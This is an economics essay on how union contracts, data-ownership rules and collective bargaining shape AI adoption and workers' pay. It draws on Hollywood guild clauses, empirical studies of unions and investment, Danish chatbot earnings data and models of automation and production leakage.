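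The first survey also asked those who had seen the training video which rules they would like at their workplace. Individual ownership was the most popular, supported by about 70 percent according to the draft's text and 64 percent according to its chart. Joint ownership and a ban on using work data for AI each had 46 percent. On average, people would give up 2.1 percent of their salary for individual ownership, 1.1 percent for joint ownership and 0.5 percent for the ban, though most would give up nothing. Workers preferred the rule that, according to the model, may protect their pay least. The survey's description of individual ownership did not mention that a colleague's sale of data could lower their own pay.

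In a Financial Times article summarized by MIT News, Danielle Li, one of the three economists, urged people to press for "clearer rights over the data generated by their work and compensation for it." In the model, how such rights affect pay depends on whether workers hold them individually or together.

### Notice from studios, consent from advertisers

The training clauses in Hollywood's 2026 contracts leave control with the studios. Studios have to notify the writers' guild of a license for AI training, and discuss it on request, only if all of these conditions in the memorandum of agreement published by WGA (2026) hold:

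- The license goes to a company that is not affiliated with the studio.
- The studio receives compensation for it.
- The AI system is commercially available and open to the public.
- The purpose of the training is to create new outputs.

Under this clause, a studio does not have to notify the guild when it trains its own system on its scripts or licenses them to a sister company. The guild can still raise these uses at the meetings on AI that it may request at least twice a year. The duty to give notice arises when a company "grants" a license, and the clause sets no deadline, so the guild may learn of a deal only after the studio has signed it. The actors' contract has almost the same clause for recorded performances, according to the Association of Talent Agents. That contract also bars producers from using performers' fingerprints, palmprints or iris scans for purposes unrelated to the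 film, except for security systems such as door scanners.

Suppose a studio could license its scripts for 400 without the guild's consent. If talks with the guild fail, the studio still has its 400, so there is no surplus to share and the standard model predicts that writers get nothing. If the studio needed the guild's consent, it would lose the 400 without a deal, and the writers would get 200 if their share of the surplus, β, were one half, or 40 if it were 0.1. The guild can learn from notice what AI developers pay for scripts, which could help it in the next contract talks, but the studio can insist on appropriate confidentiality agreements before it discusses a license.

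The actors' union won a stronger rule from advertisers a year earlier. In an answer to members on its page about the *2025 Commercials Contracts*, SAG-AFTRA says that advertisers cannot use performers' data to train AI without the union's consent, and it describes the contracts' limits on training as the first of their kind. The union's announcement of the ratification vote, SAG-AFTRA (2025), mentions a ban on training without consent but does not specify whose. If the answer to members is right, the rule resembles joint ownership in the model, because no performer can undercut the others. The contracts also require an advertiser to destroy a performer's digital replica once the period of use ends for the last commercial made with it, unless the performer agrees otherwise.

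Advertisers probably gave up less by accepting this rule than studios would have, because an advertiser's main business is selling its products, while a studio owns a large library of films and scripts that it can license.

A consent rule doesn't guarantee a good price. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) points out that anyone can copy information at almost no cost, so competition pushes its price toward zero. A union may be the only seller of its members' performances, but an AI developer can often train on something else. To strengthen sellers' position, the paper proposes trusted intermediaries that would bargain for groups of information producers, and better tools for estimating what each person's data is worth. Such estimates could help a union divide the money between its experts and novices, but they could also show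 the experts how much more they might earn by selling alone.

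## What studies measure about adoption and pay

Individual contracts record what particular unions and employers agreed, but only studies of many firms can show whether bargaining makes firms invest less and how much of the gain from new technology reaches workers. Most research on investment predates generative AI and covers factories, machinery, and research and development (R&D). The evidence on AI mostly concerns pay.

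### Union firms and close votes in the United States

For *Labor Unions and the Economic Performance of Firms* (1991), Hirsch asked publicly traded US manufacturers how much of their workforce had union contracts and matched the answers to company data for 1968 to 1980. Firms with extensive union coverage invested less in physical capital and in R&D than similar firms with little or none. They also had lower profits and market values, though the differences varied a lot between industries.

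Hirsch also found that the unions' gains came mainly from the ordinary returns on physical capital and R&D and from windfalls due to shifts in demand, and less from monopoly profits. A union that takes part of the return on a new machine makes the machine less worthwhile to the firm, which doesn't happen if the union takes only monopoly profits. *Union Rent Seeking, Intangible Capital, and Market Value of the Firm* (Connolly, Hirsch and Hirschey, 1986) had earlier found the same pattern in stock-market values, where unionization reduced the return on a firm's R&D.

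Hirsch later surveyed the literature in *Unionization and Economic Performance*, published by the Fraser Institute, a Canadian free-market think tank. The survey put profits at unionized firms 10 to 20 percent below those at other firms. Unions' effects on productivity were too small to cover the higher wages, so most of the gain to workers came out of profits.

These studies compare different firms, and a firm may have both a union and low investment because it is old and in a shrinking industry. In Britain this seems to explain the whole pattern. Cardullo and Sulis describe two British studies in which the negative link between unions and R&D disappeared once the researchers accounted for unions being rarer at new and high-tech companies. The same kind of analysis on US data still found a clear link.

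Close union elections allow a fairer comparison because chance largely decides whether a union gets 49 or 51 percent of the vote. In *Do unions affect innovation?*, Bradley, Kim and Tian studied 8,809 US elections held between 1980 and 2002, each with at least 100 voters. Three years after the vote, firms where the union had narrowly won had 8.7 percent fewer patents than firms where it had narrowly lost. Other inventors also cited those firms' patents 12.5 percent less often, which suggests that the inventions were less important. The effect was not statistically significant in states with right-to-work laws, which weaken unions by banning contracts that require workers to join a union or pay it fees.

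Many firms had no patents, and the average was only 0.34, so the researchers added one to each count before taking logarithms. The 8.7 percent is therefore a fall in "patents plus one", not an 8.7 percent fall in patents. The method is also most reliable for close votes, and Bradley and colleagues warn against applying the result to unions that win easily. Patents measure invention rather than adoption, and a firm that invents less may still buy other companies' machines or software as readily as before.

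Bradley and colleagues found that after a union win, firms cut R&D spending, their inventors became less productive, and some of the most innovative ones left. Hold-up is only one possible cause. The researchers suggest that inventors may leave because unions narrow pay differences, and that job protection may lead some workers to put in less effort. They also cite a 2004 study by DiNardo and Lee, which used close votes too and found that unions had little effect on wages, output or business survival. If a new union barely raises pay, firms would seem to have little reason to fear losing their returns on research to it. Hold-up could still explain the cuts if firms reduced their research before the union had anything to claim.

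The evidence from stock prices is just as ambiguous. *Long-Run Impacts of Unions on Firms*, by Lee and Mas, studies union elections from 1961 to 1999. Shareholders lost an average of at least $40,500 per unionized worker when share prices were followed after union wins, but the loss was close to zero when narrow wins were compared with narrow losses. Close votes may understate the effect of a strong union, since a union that wins with 51 percent may be too weak to claim much. The larger figure may overstate the effect, because firms where unions win easily may have been heading for trouble anyway.

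### Workers on German company boards

A change in German law allowed a similar comparison for another kind of worker power, seats on company boards. Until August 1994, stock corporations had to give a third of their board seats to workers' representatives. The reform abolished this requirement for companies incorporated later but kept it for existing ones. In *Labor in the Boardroom*, Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2021) compared companies founded shortly before and after the change. They used limited liability companies, whose rules did not change, to check that the difference wasn't due to age. Two of them also worked on the Austrian study of unemployment benefits described in the first section.

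Jäger and colleagues found that having workers on company boards had no effect on wages or on labor's share of income, and that companies with worker directors had long-term capital stocks 40 to 50 percent larger. If hold-up were the main effect of worker power, these companies would have paid more and invested less. Hold-up could still have explained the flat wages, since firms that had stopped investing would have had less to share, but the larger capital stocks make that explanation unlikely.

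The effect of board seats on investment is less certain. The working paper, Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2019), said that board seats raise investment, while the published version says only that they do so "if anything". A gap of 40 to 50 percent is also surprisingly large for a change that did not affect wages. Cardullo and Sulis, who review this research and similar work on Finland, describe the effects of board representation as small or negligible.

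The study provides little evidence about strong unions, because workers with a third of the board seats can ask questions, see the figures and argue, but shareholders can outvote them. Cardullo and Sulis suggest other reasons why the seats may have changed so little. German unions already had informal influence, workers and firms already cooperated well, and agreements made above the level of the firm left little room to bargain over pay.

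### Pay after the investment, or the investment itself

The American and German results conflict less than they seem to, because the workers in the two studies had power over different things. An American union bargains over pay and conditions repeatedly, often after the firm has invested. In the hold-up example, this later bargaining kept the firm from investing once workers' share of the surplus passed 4/7. A worker on a German board takes part in the investment decision but does not set pay there.

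Board seats may also make it easier to agree in advance on a share of the net saving, because directors who see the accounts can tell whether the firm has overstated its set-up cost.

British data allow a more direct test, because some firms there bargained only over pay and others also bargained over hiring and firing. According to Cardullo and Sulis, R&D was lower where unions were stronger in firms that bargained only over pay. In firms that bargained over both, R&D rose with union strength at first and fell only when unions became very strong. One explanation is that a weak union that dislikes risk uses extra power to protect jobs instead of raising pay. The firm then produces more while its rival cuts back, and the bigger market makes research worth more to the firm. Dowrick and Spencer's model had left open whether bargaining over pay alone would discourage new technology, and the results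 for firms that bargained only over pay suggest that it did.

Cardullo and Sulis report a similar pattern in Germany, where firms with both a works council and a sector-wide pay agreement were more likely to introduce new products or processes. The sector agreement settles most pay issues outside the firm, so managers can discuss a new system with the council without reopening wages. But sector agreements alone seemed to reduce product innovation, and earlier studies found that works councils had no significant effect on investment in physical capital. Studies of British and Norwegian firms found that unions can increase product innovation even when they bargain at a single plant, apparently because workers have a say in how the firm introduces the change.

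*Do unions affect innovation in Italy?* (2018) found that unionized Italian firms were more likely to file patents than non-union competitors. This is only a correlation, and it could arise if large firms are more likely both to file patents and to be unionized.

A study of manufacturing in 11 OECD countries from 1980 to 2000 supports the hold-up theory. Investment was lower where union contracts covered more workers, and the gap was larger in industries whose investments are hard to resell. But coverage is a poor measure of union power. In France in 2016, union contracts covered 98 percent of workers, while 11 percent belonged to unions.

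The finding about resale matters most for AI. Unions probably discourage firms from renting AI by subscription less than they discourage research, because a firm that rents has little sunk investment to lose.

### What Danish workers gained from chatbots

The most detailed evidence on AI and pay comes from Denmark. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*) surveyed workers in 11 occupations that AI chatbots can help with, including teachers, journalists, office clerks and software developers. About 25,000 of the 115,000 people invited responded, from 7,000 workplaces. The researchers linked the answers to government records of each person's earnings and hours, then compared chatbot users with non-users before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

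Chatbot users earned about 9 percent more than non-users where the employer encouraged chatbots and about 4 percent more where it did not, but these gaps existed before ChatGPT. By December 2024 the gaps had not widened, and the data rule out an average effect on pay of more than 2 percent. Pay didn't rise faster even for people who used chatbots every day or who said they saved more than an hour a day.

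An earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard 2025), directly estimated the pass-through from time savings to pay. Users saved an average of 2.8 percent of their working hours, and 3 to 7 percent of that gain reached them as higher earnings. On a job that pays 100, the time saved is worth 2.8, and the worker would receive between 0.08 and 0.20. The standard bargaining model predicts 0.28 when β is 0.1.

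One reason pay might fall short of that prediction is that a chatbot may also make the job easier to fill some other way. A chatbot that makes a worker's output worth 2.8 more adds to the surplus, but if the job becomes easier to fill, the firm's outside option rises, which reduces the surplus. Pay stays flat if the two effects are the same size.

The pass-through figure of 3 to 7 percent is less certain than the finding that earnings barely changed. The 2025 version ruled out earnings effects above 1 percent, but 1 percent is more than a third of 2.8 percent, so the earnings records alone could not exclude a much higher pass-through. The 2026 version leaves the figure out of its main text and relies more on asking people directly. In that version, 97.7 percent of users said that chatbots had not affected their earnings, and the average effect users reported was between 0 and 0.5 percent,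 depending on their occupation and employer.

Workers also took little of the gain as free time. In the survey, 85 percent of users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, and fewer than 10 percent said they took more breaks or leisure. Some of those tasks exist only because of AI. About 35 percent of the new AI-related work was reviewing AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance, and many teachers said they had to check for homework written by AI. Employers may therefore have gained less than the 2.8 percent, which would leave less to share.

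Many workers also started using chatbots without any agreement. Among workers whose employer offered no encouragement, tools or training, 41 percent had still used a chatbot at work, compared with 93 percent where the employer offered all three. A contract clause about what the firm buys wouldn't cover people who use chatbots without the employer's support, and an employer that doesn't know who is saving time has no reason to pay them for it.

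### Central bargaining, new jobs and young workers

Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect of AI on pay in any of the 11 Danish occupations, and no systematic difference between those with collective and individual bargaining. A central collective agreement sets teachers' pay, while software developers and marketing staff mostly negotiate their own. If individual bargaining let workers claim their own gains, developers' pay should have risen more than teachers'.

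This comparison is a weak test of what unions do for workers who use AI. Developers and marketing staff reported saving more time than teachers, so the groups differ in more than their bargaining. The estimates for single occupations are also imprecise. In the 2025 version, they could generally rule out only effects larger than 6 percent, more than twice the average time saving. They would therefore not detect the effect of a union that won its members half of the gain.

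The people whose earnings did rise had mostly changed jobs. Chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have moved to a new occupation, and the earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. AI seems to have helped workers when it improved their outside option and they took it. But people often change occupation because they have found better pay, so AI may not have caused the whole difference. The workers who moved were also too few to raise average earnings.

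If chatbots had raised or lowered pay for everyone in an occupation, comparing users with non-users would not have shown it. Humlum and Vestergaard checked for this and found that the 11 occupations' share of all Danish earnings had stayed at about 20 percent. Almost all non-users also said that AI had not affected their pay.

American studies that compare whole occupations report slightly more positive results. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) found that earnings rose in occupations more exposed to AI, with little effect on unemployment. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (Fruits and Stout, 2026), a review for a US think tank, cites a study by Hartley and colleagues that also found small positive effects on wages. Demand for exposed occupations could have grown for other reasons, so these studies are less able than the Danish one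 to isolate the effect of AI.

Average pay leaves out people whom firms never hired. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) reports that US employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by about 11 percent between November 2022 and June 2026. Humlum and Vestergaard also found a decline among young Danish workers, but it was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. Those workplaces could account for at most about a quarter of the decline. Comparing workplaces this way would miss the effect if firms stopped hiring juniors because they expected AI to replace them, whether or not they had adopted it yet.

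A union would find it hard to bargain over such losses, because the people who bear them are not yet members. Its current members might gain if their employer hired fewer beginners and shared the savings with them.

The Danish records end in December 2024, and AI has become far more capable since then. Firms and workers have little to bargain over when a tool saves a worker 3 percent of the day, but much more when a system does the whole job, as in the running example. Such a system also gives the firm a much stronger fallback.

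### A 4 percent gain at European firms

Larger gains have appeared in data on whole firms. Researchers from the Bank for International Settlements and the European Investment Bank studied more than 12,000 European firms. They found that AI raised output per worker by 4 percent on average without reducing employment in the short run, according to Slashdot's *Study of 12,000 EU Firms Finds AI's Productivity Gains Are Real*.

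Firms that adopt AI may be better run than others, so a simple comparison would overstate AI's effect. To avoid this, the researchers matched each European firm with American firms of similar size, sector and investment. They used the American firms' adoption rate to measure how likely the European firm was to adopt AI for reasons unrelated to its own management. This method works only if whatever led the American firms to adopt AI affected European output only through AI. A worldwide boom in an industry could break that condition by encouraging AI use and raising output per worker in both Europe and America.

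The gains went mostly to medium and large firms. Forty-five percent of large firms had deployed AI, compared with 24 percent of small ones. This fits the running example, in which a firm with only four suitable jobs could not recover the set-up cost.

If workers received 3 to 7 percent of a gain, as estimated in Denmark, a 4 percent gain would raise their pay by 0.1 to 0.3 percent. Pay per worker also rose little in the US industry data that Makridis and Johnston studied.

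Unions can shift far more money than this when they bargain over everything a firm earns. Using a model of French manufacturing, Azkarate-Askasua and Zerecero estimate that without unions, average wages would be 28 percent lower and labor's share of income 13.9 percentage points lower, while output would fall by only 0.67 percent. The simulation does not include unions' effect on investment in new technology, so these figures leave out the main drawback that Hirsch and Bradley et al. describe.

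### Why firms automate well-paid jobs first

A firm's saving from AI can be much larger than the gain to the economy. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argue that firms have the strongest reason to automate jobs that pay workers more than they could earn elsewhere. When a firm automates such a job, part of its saving is pay that workers lose, which adds nothing to output.

Suppose a job pays 100, the worker could earn 70 elsewhere, and AI does the job for 60. The firm saves 40 by switching to AI, but the worker loses 30, so the two together gain only 10.

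The same calculation shows why firms may choose the wrong jobs to automate. The table compares this job with one that pays what the worker could earn elsewhere.

| | Well-paid job | Ordinary job |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 100 | 75 |
| What the worker could earn elsewhere | 70 | 75 |
| Cost of AI | 60 | 60 |
| Firm's saving | 40 | 15 |
| Worker's loss | 30 | 0 |
| Gain to both together | 10 | 15 |

A firm that could automate only one of these jobs would choose the well-paid one, although automating the other would create more value.

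Automation can even destroy value. If AI cost 85 per job, the firm would save 15 by automating the well-paid job, but the worker would lose 30, leaving the two of them 15 worse off overall. The firm uses AI whenever it costs less than the worker's pay, which is 100 here, but the two sides gain overall only when AI costs less than the worker could earn elsewhere, which is 70. The firm would therefore install AI that costs between 70 and 100, even though doing so destroys value.

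This waste occurs only if pay cannot fall. If the worker could agree to take 80, the firm would keep the worker instead of paying 85 for AI, and both would be better off than with automation. A union rate, a legal minimum, or an employer's own policy of paying extra to keep staff motivated can rule out such a deal.

The argument assumes that what workers could earn elsewhere reflects what they would produce there. It also leaves out customers. If high pay had raised prices and reduced sales, automating the job could let the firm sell more, which would add to the gain of 10. Even people who would not mind workers losing pay above the going rate should not count the full 40 as growth.

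Productivity studies can make this mistake because a firm's records show what it saved but not what its former workers now produce. A study that valued each worker's time at the old wage would record a gain of 40 in the example. The problem is probably small in the European data, since employment at those firms didn't fall. Unlike the workers in the example, chatbot users in the Danish data who changed occupation have so far moved, on average, into better-paid ones.

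When a union wins higher pay for a job, the firm has more reason to automate it, as the minimum-wage studies suggest. But if the firm must get the workers' consent or pay a fee equal to their loss, it also has to count that loss of 30 when deciding whether to automate.

### When AI lowers the quality of a job

AI can also worsen a well-paid job without taking it over. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) models a firm that can see a worker's results but not how much care the worker takes. The firm has to pay extra to make taking care worthwhile for the worker, and AI can make that extra pay too expensive.

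Suppose careful work always produces something worth 100, while careless work does so six times in ten and otherwise produces nothing. The worker needs 40 to make up for the effort of careful work, or 20 for careless work, and has an alternative worth 5. The firm pays only for success. Careful work raises the chance of being paid by 40 percentage points, but the worker needs 20 more to make up for the extra effort, so the firm has to pay at least 50 per success to get careful work. At that pay, the firm earns 50. If it settled for careless work, it would pay 25 on average and earn 35.

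AI makes careless work much easier but careful work only slightly easier, cutting the effort required to 10 and 38 respectively. Because careful work now takes 28 more effort, the pay needed to secure it rises to 70. That would leave the firm with 30, so it accepts careless work, pays 15 on average and earns 45.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of work | Careful | Careless |
| Worker's average pay | 50 | 15 |
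| Worker's pay minus effort | 10 | 5 |
| Firm's profit | 50 | 45 |

The firm and its workers both end up worse off, even though AI made the work easier. Workers would still use AI, because at the old pay of 50, using it and taking less care would leave them with 20 on average after subtracting effort, instead of 10. The firm foresees this and changes the job.

The result depends on AI helping careless work more than careful work. If AI had also cut the effort of careful work by 10, the required pay would have stayed at 50 and the worker would have been 10 better off. Fahn and colleagues base the assumption that AI helps careless work more on experiments in which AI helped weaker performers most, and they have not tested the model's predictions about pay.

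In the model, workers whose cooperation the firm needs resist AI most where they would lose the extra pay that comes with a good job. In the example, the firm would have reason to agree with them, because an AI ban it could enforce would restore its profit to 50.

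## When production moves to firms that are not bound

A union contract binds only the employers that signed it. If its rules on AI make work more expensive, customers can take that work to other firms, and the rules may then protect fewer jobs than they appear to.

### How to measure leakage

Leakage, the work that reappears at firms the rule doesn't cover, can be written as a ratio:

leakage = rise in output at uncovered firms ÷ fall in output at covered firms

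If a rule cuts covered output from 100 to 80 units and uncovered output rises by 15, leakage is 15 / 20 = 75 percent. The other 5 units are no longer produced.

The formula should count only changes that the rule caused. Suppose the covered firms would have lost 12 of the 20 in a slump anyway, and the uncovered firms gained 12 of their 15 because of a tax credit. The rule then caused a loss of 8 at the covered firms and a gain of 3 at the uncovered firms, so leakage is 3/8, or 38 percent.

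A rule can still work when leakage is high. If the covered firms would otherwise have given all 100 jobs to AI, people still do 80 of them with 75 percent leakage, and AI does 15.

In the running example, a producer whose contract bans AI pays 100 per job, while an unbound producer with ten jobs pays 60. An unbound producer with only four jobs would still hire people.

### What keeps work at signatories

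An unbound producer saves 400 on the ten jobs. The film in the earlier example earned 1,600 on average, so the saving is worthwhile only if being unbound reduces the film's revenue by less than a quarter. For a film that earned 16,000, a loss of 2.5 percent would cancel the saving. Leakage should therefore be greatest in cheap formats and smallest for big films.

An unbound film might earn less partly because it lacks star actors. SAG-AFTRA forbids its members to work for producers that have not signed its agreement, so an unbound producer cannot hire most well-known American actors. This ban matters less as AI improves, because it does not affect a producer that needs no actors.

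Signatories also have an advantage in distribution, since the largest studios and streaming services have signed. But the actors' AI clauses apply to work that a producer makes itself, so a signatory that buys a finished film from an unbound studio may avoid them.

Copyright is a third obstacle. US law protects only works with a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). A producer whose staff write the script and edit the film still owns those contributions, but rivals may be free to copy images that AI generated on its own. Audiences may also prefer films with human actors.

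Some contract terms still apply when an employer moves production. The actors' 2026 contract includes rules on foreign holidays and on housing for performers who relocate abroad, according to the Association of Talent Agents, so a signatory studio that shoots in London is still bound toward the union's members there. The contract's rules on replica transfers can also still bind a studio after it sells a replica. Runaway production, the film industry's name for work that leaves for cheaper places, therefore becomes leakage from an AI rule when the studio fills roles with local performers whom the contract doesn't cover.

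### A race that firms would rather not run

Restraint can be costly to a firm even if no customer leaves. In the model of *The AI Layoff Trap*, identical firms sell the same product at the same price, and each decides what fraction of its tasks to automate. The result depends on four quantities:

- s is the saving per automated task, or the wage w minus the cost of AI, c.
- ℓ is the spending that the sector loses per automated task. It equals λ(1 − η)w, where λ is the share of income that workers spend on the sector's product and η is the share of lost pay that displaced workers replace, for example through new jobs or benefits.
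- N is the number of firms.
- k measures how quickly the cost of fitting AI into the firm rises as it automates more.

Each firm automates a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its tasks, but the firms would earn the most together if each automated (s − ℓ)/k. The shares differ because a firm keeps the whole saving s from replacing a worker, while the worker's lost spending ℓ is divided among all N firms.

In the running example, a person costs 100 per task and AI costs 30 before set-up. Let λ = 0.5, η = 0.3, N = 7 and k = 100, proportions that the paper uses in one of its illustrations. Then s = 70 and ℓ = 35. Each firm automates (70 − 5)/100 = 65 percent of its tasks, although all seven would earn more if each automated only (70 − 35)/100 = 35 percent.

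The table shows how one firm's profit changes, compared with no automation anywhere, if each firm has 200 tasks.

| | Other six automate 35% | Other six automate 65% |
|---|---|---|
| This firm automates 35% | 1,225 | −575 |
| This firm automates 65% | 2,125 | 325 |

Each firm earns 900 more by automating 65 percent than by stopping at 35 percent, whatever the others do. If the seven firms agreed to stop at 35 percent, each would therefore have a reason to break the agreement. If they all broke it, each would end up with 325 instead of 1,225, and the workers displaced from each firm would lose 9,100 instead of 4,900, after replacing 30 percent of their pay.

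### Could a binding contract do better?

*The AI Layoff Trap* considers two kinds of bargaining. In the first, a firm bargains with its own workers, who may win severance pay. This reduces automation but doesn't remove the problem, because much of the harm falls on rival firms, which have no part in the talks. In the second, some firms form a coalition. If M of the N firms join, each member automates (s − Mℓ/N)/k of its tasks. With seven firms, a coalition of four would automate 50 percent of its members' tasks, while the other three firms would automate 65 percent of theirs.

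Only a coalition of all seven would reach 35 percent, and the paper argues that it would not last because members gain by cheating, rivals cannot see how much a firm has automated, and automation is hard to undo once cheating is discovered. The paper concludes that collective bargaining faces the same obstacle as these voluntary pacts.

That conclusion goes further than the model, which doesn't include a union contract that binds every firm in a sector. Such a contract would remove some of the obstacles, because an arbitrator could enforce it and union members inside each firm could see what the AI was doing, as Politico's journalists did. If it required people to do at least 65 percent of the tasks, each firm would earn 1,225 instead of 325, so employers would have a reason to sign.

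A fee of 30 on each automated task would also bring the rate down to 35 percent. This fee equals the tax that the paper recommends, ℓ(1 − 1/N). But each firm would pay 2,100 in fees, more than the 900 it gains when all firms automate less. Employers would probably resist the fee unless they got much of the money back, for example through smaller raises.

Getting every firm to sign is the hard part. If six firms accept the staffing rule and one stays out, the outsider earns 2,125 and the six earn 925 each. Every firm would therefore like its rivals to be bound while it stays free. The paper acknowledges a similar weakness in its own remedy, because a tax in one country could push AI adoption offshore.

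The trap is also much weaker in a single industry than in a whole economy. Workers might spend half their income on everything the economy produces, but film workers spend only a small share of theirs on films. With λ at 0.01, the firms would automate 69.9 percent of their tasks, when the best joint rate was 69.3 percent. In Hollywood, the reason to bind every producer is that production could move to unbound firms, not that automation would reduce demand for films.

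### Film and television work leaving Los Angeles

Los Angeles has lost a lot of film work since 2019, but union rules are not necessarily to blame. *LA Film Industry Faces Crisis* (Hall, 2026) reports a county study that found that theatrical film production fell 52 percent between 2019 and 2025. The study attributes more than three-quarters of the fall to lost market share. Film and television employment in 2025 was 36 percent below its 2022 peak.

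However, the decline began long before 2023, when writers and actors won their first substantial AI protections from the studios. The share of major studios' film spending that went to movies shot at least partly in the United States fell from 74 percent in 1999 to 42 percent in 2024, according to an Ernst & Young study commissioned by Hollywood unions (Fuster, 2026, *Hollywood Spends More Than Half of Its Film Budgets Outside the US*). The unions had an interest in showing a large loss because they were campaigning for a federal tax incentive at the time. But the Los Angeles County Department of Economic Opportunity's *Advancing the Resilience of the Film and Television Industry In Los Angeles* (2025) also describes a gradual loss of market share over decades.

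The industry also began making less after 2022, with orders for US streaming shows falling 41 percent by 2025, according to MediaPost's *Production Outlook* (2026). Hall's figures imply that Los Angeles made about as many streaming series in 2025 as in 2019, roughly 98 compared with 90, even though its share of the national total fell from 34.6 to 23.6 percent.

Spending by country gives a rough idea of how much work moved and how much disappeared. ProdPro's *2025 TV & Film Outlook Report* (2025) covers projects with budgets of at least $40 million. US spending on them fell by 26 percent, or about $5.1 billion, between 2022 and 2024. Spending in Canada, Britain, Australia and New Zealand rose by a total of about $0.45 billion, equal to about 9 percent of the US decline.

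This ratio probably understates the shift, because those countries might also have lost work if they had not taken some from the United States. If spending had fallen by the same percentage in all five countries, the US would have lost about $2.8 billion. The other $2.3 billion, or 45 percent of its loss, came from a drop in its share of the five countries' total spending. These figures don't measure leakage from AI rules, because much of the work that moved still belonged to signatory studios.

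Tax credits explain much of the recent pattern. FilmLA, which issues film permits in Los Angeles, counts shoot days, each of which allows one crew to film on location for up to 24 hours. *On-Location Filming in LA Drops 4.8%* (2026) reports that shoot days for film and television projects with state tax credits rose from 242 in the third quarter of 2025 to 505 a year later. Shoot days for features, dramas and comedies without credits fell by about a fifth, from 904 to 714.

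The AI clauses in union contracts don't depend on whether a production has a tax credit, so they are unlikely to explain why one group doubled while the other shrank. The comparison exaggerates the credit's effect, since some projects that received it would have filmed in Los Angeles anyway. The CBS drama *Tracker* is a clearer case. According to its showrunner, it moved from British Columbia to Los Angeles for its fourth season because of the credit.

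The Los Angeles County Economic Development Corporation cites an analysis by Alec Workman in which films that received credits increased their California spending by an average of 966 percent. The average is probably that high because some films would otherwise have spent almost nothing in the state.

Nobody appears to have estimated how much work the AI rules have driven away. Permit data cannot show this, because a scene that moved to Vancouver, one that AI generated and one that a studio cancelled all look the same in them. The new dubbing rule, which covers films that start shooting on or after July 1, 2027, could provide better evidence. If the rule matters to studios, an unusual number of films should start shooting in June 2027, or studios should make more films outside the contract afterward.

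### Micro-dramas, commercials and AI studios

Leakage is most likely in cheaper formats such as micro-dramas, which are series shot vertically for phones, usually in episodes of a minute or two. The clause on micro-dramas in the actors' 2026 contract sets no minimum pay. If a member of the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the studios, starts making them on more than an experimental basis, the union can ask to discuss terms. If the talks fail, the union can publish recommendations for actors to consider when they negotiate individually.

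Until the two sides agree on something better, a studio's micro-dramas fall under a looser agreement for online programs, which has negotiable rates and omits some of the contract's usual terms. Work can therefore move to weaker rules without leaving a signatory studio if the studio makes a different kind of show.

In the third quarter of 2026, shoot days in Los Angeles rose by 78 for online content, which includes vertical shows, and fell by 106 for commercials. These figures are poor evidence of leakage, even though the gain is 74 percent of the loss, almost the same as the leakage in the first example. A vertical show doesn't replace a car advertisement, commercials receive no California tax credit, and the permit figures don't separate union from non-union work.

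Advertisers that have not signed the commercials contract owe none of its charges for AI, so a synthetic performer costs them only the AI. An advertiser still has to sign to use a famous actor, but not to use an anonymous face. Even signatories owe no fixed charge for commercials with no human principals, so they can get some of the saving without leaving the contract.

A studio that has used AI from the start may have no actors to organize. Such studios can also be based anywhere, and Particle6, the company behind the AI actress Tilly Norwood, is in London. There appear to be no public data on how many jobs AI studios have taken from signatories, or whether their films would have been made if they had needed actors.

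### The video game strike and the ports

Video game performers struck from July 2024 to June 2025, mainly over AI, which gave employers an immediate reason to use performers not bound by the union's contract. Some publishers recast roles, and some released characters without English voices. In September 2024 SAG-AFTRA accused Formosa Interactive, a company that records game voices, of trying to move a struck game to a shell company so it could hire non-union actors.

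Some employers instead signed interim agreements that included the union's proposed AI terms, which let them hire union members during the strike. These agreements came to cover more than 100 games, and smaller developers could use them to hire union actors while their larger rivals could not. In July 2025 members ratified a contract that requires consent for digital replicas and lets performers suspend that consent during a strike. Nobody seems to have counted the roles that went to non-union actors, and a strike over any issue would have diverted work.

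Importers have often sent cargo through ports on the other coast when a dock strike looked likely, so cargo does respond to labor disputes. The effect of automation rules is less clear. The East and Gulf Coasts have gained a larger share of US container imports since the early 2000s, even though the union there resisted automated terminals and the West Coast union accepted them in 2008. This is the opposite of what we would expect if bans on automation drove cargo away, but the wider Panama Canal, which opened in 2016, and labor disputes on the West Coast may have hidden any effect of the rules.

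The dockworkers' container royalty also suggests that leakage becomes a concern when a charge is large relative to the cost of the service. The royalty is small compared with the cost of shipping a container across an ocean, and employers and the union lowered it only for some Caribbean trade, where voyages are shorter.

### Ways to close the gap

A union can bargain directly with a company whose business the main contract doesn't fit. SAG-AFTRA has had a separate contract with Netflix since 2019. They reached a tentative new agreement in November 2026, according to Fuster (2026), in *SAG-AFTRA Reaches Tentative Deal With Netflix on Stand-Alone Contract*, but the union had not yet published the terms. The 2022 contract extended coverage to voice actors who record dubs, work that would otherwise have been easy to move to non-union actors. But Netflix has also signed the main contract, so its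 separate deal does little to stop work from moving to companies that have signed neither.

Governments can remove the difference between bound and unbound firms by extending a contract to a whole industry. In France, the labor ministry can make an industry agreement binding on employers that never signed it, which helps explain why contracts there cover nearly all workers although few belong to unions. If an AI ban applied to both producers in the example, each would pay 100 per job and neither could undercut the other.

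Extending an agreement to a whole industry still does not bind foreign producers. Its reach also depends on how the law defines the industry, since a company that sells AI-made video might call itself a software firm. Extension can also bind firms that had no part in the talks to terms that suit their larger rivals. For example, a sector-wide minimum wage can lead the least productive firms to turn workers away.

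Likeness laws also apply to producers that haven't signed a contract. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 protects a person's voice as well as their name and image. A California law that took effect in 2025 makes a contract for a digital replica unenforceable in some cases, including when it lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and no lawyer or union represented the performer in the negotiations. These laws stop an unbound producer from getting an actor's replica without real consent, but they don't protect actors from losing roles to a synthetic performer that resembles no specific person.

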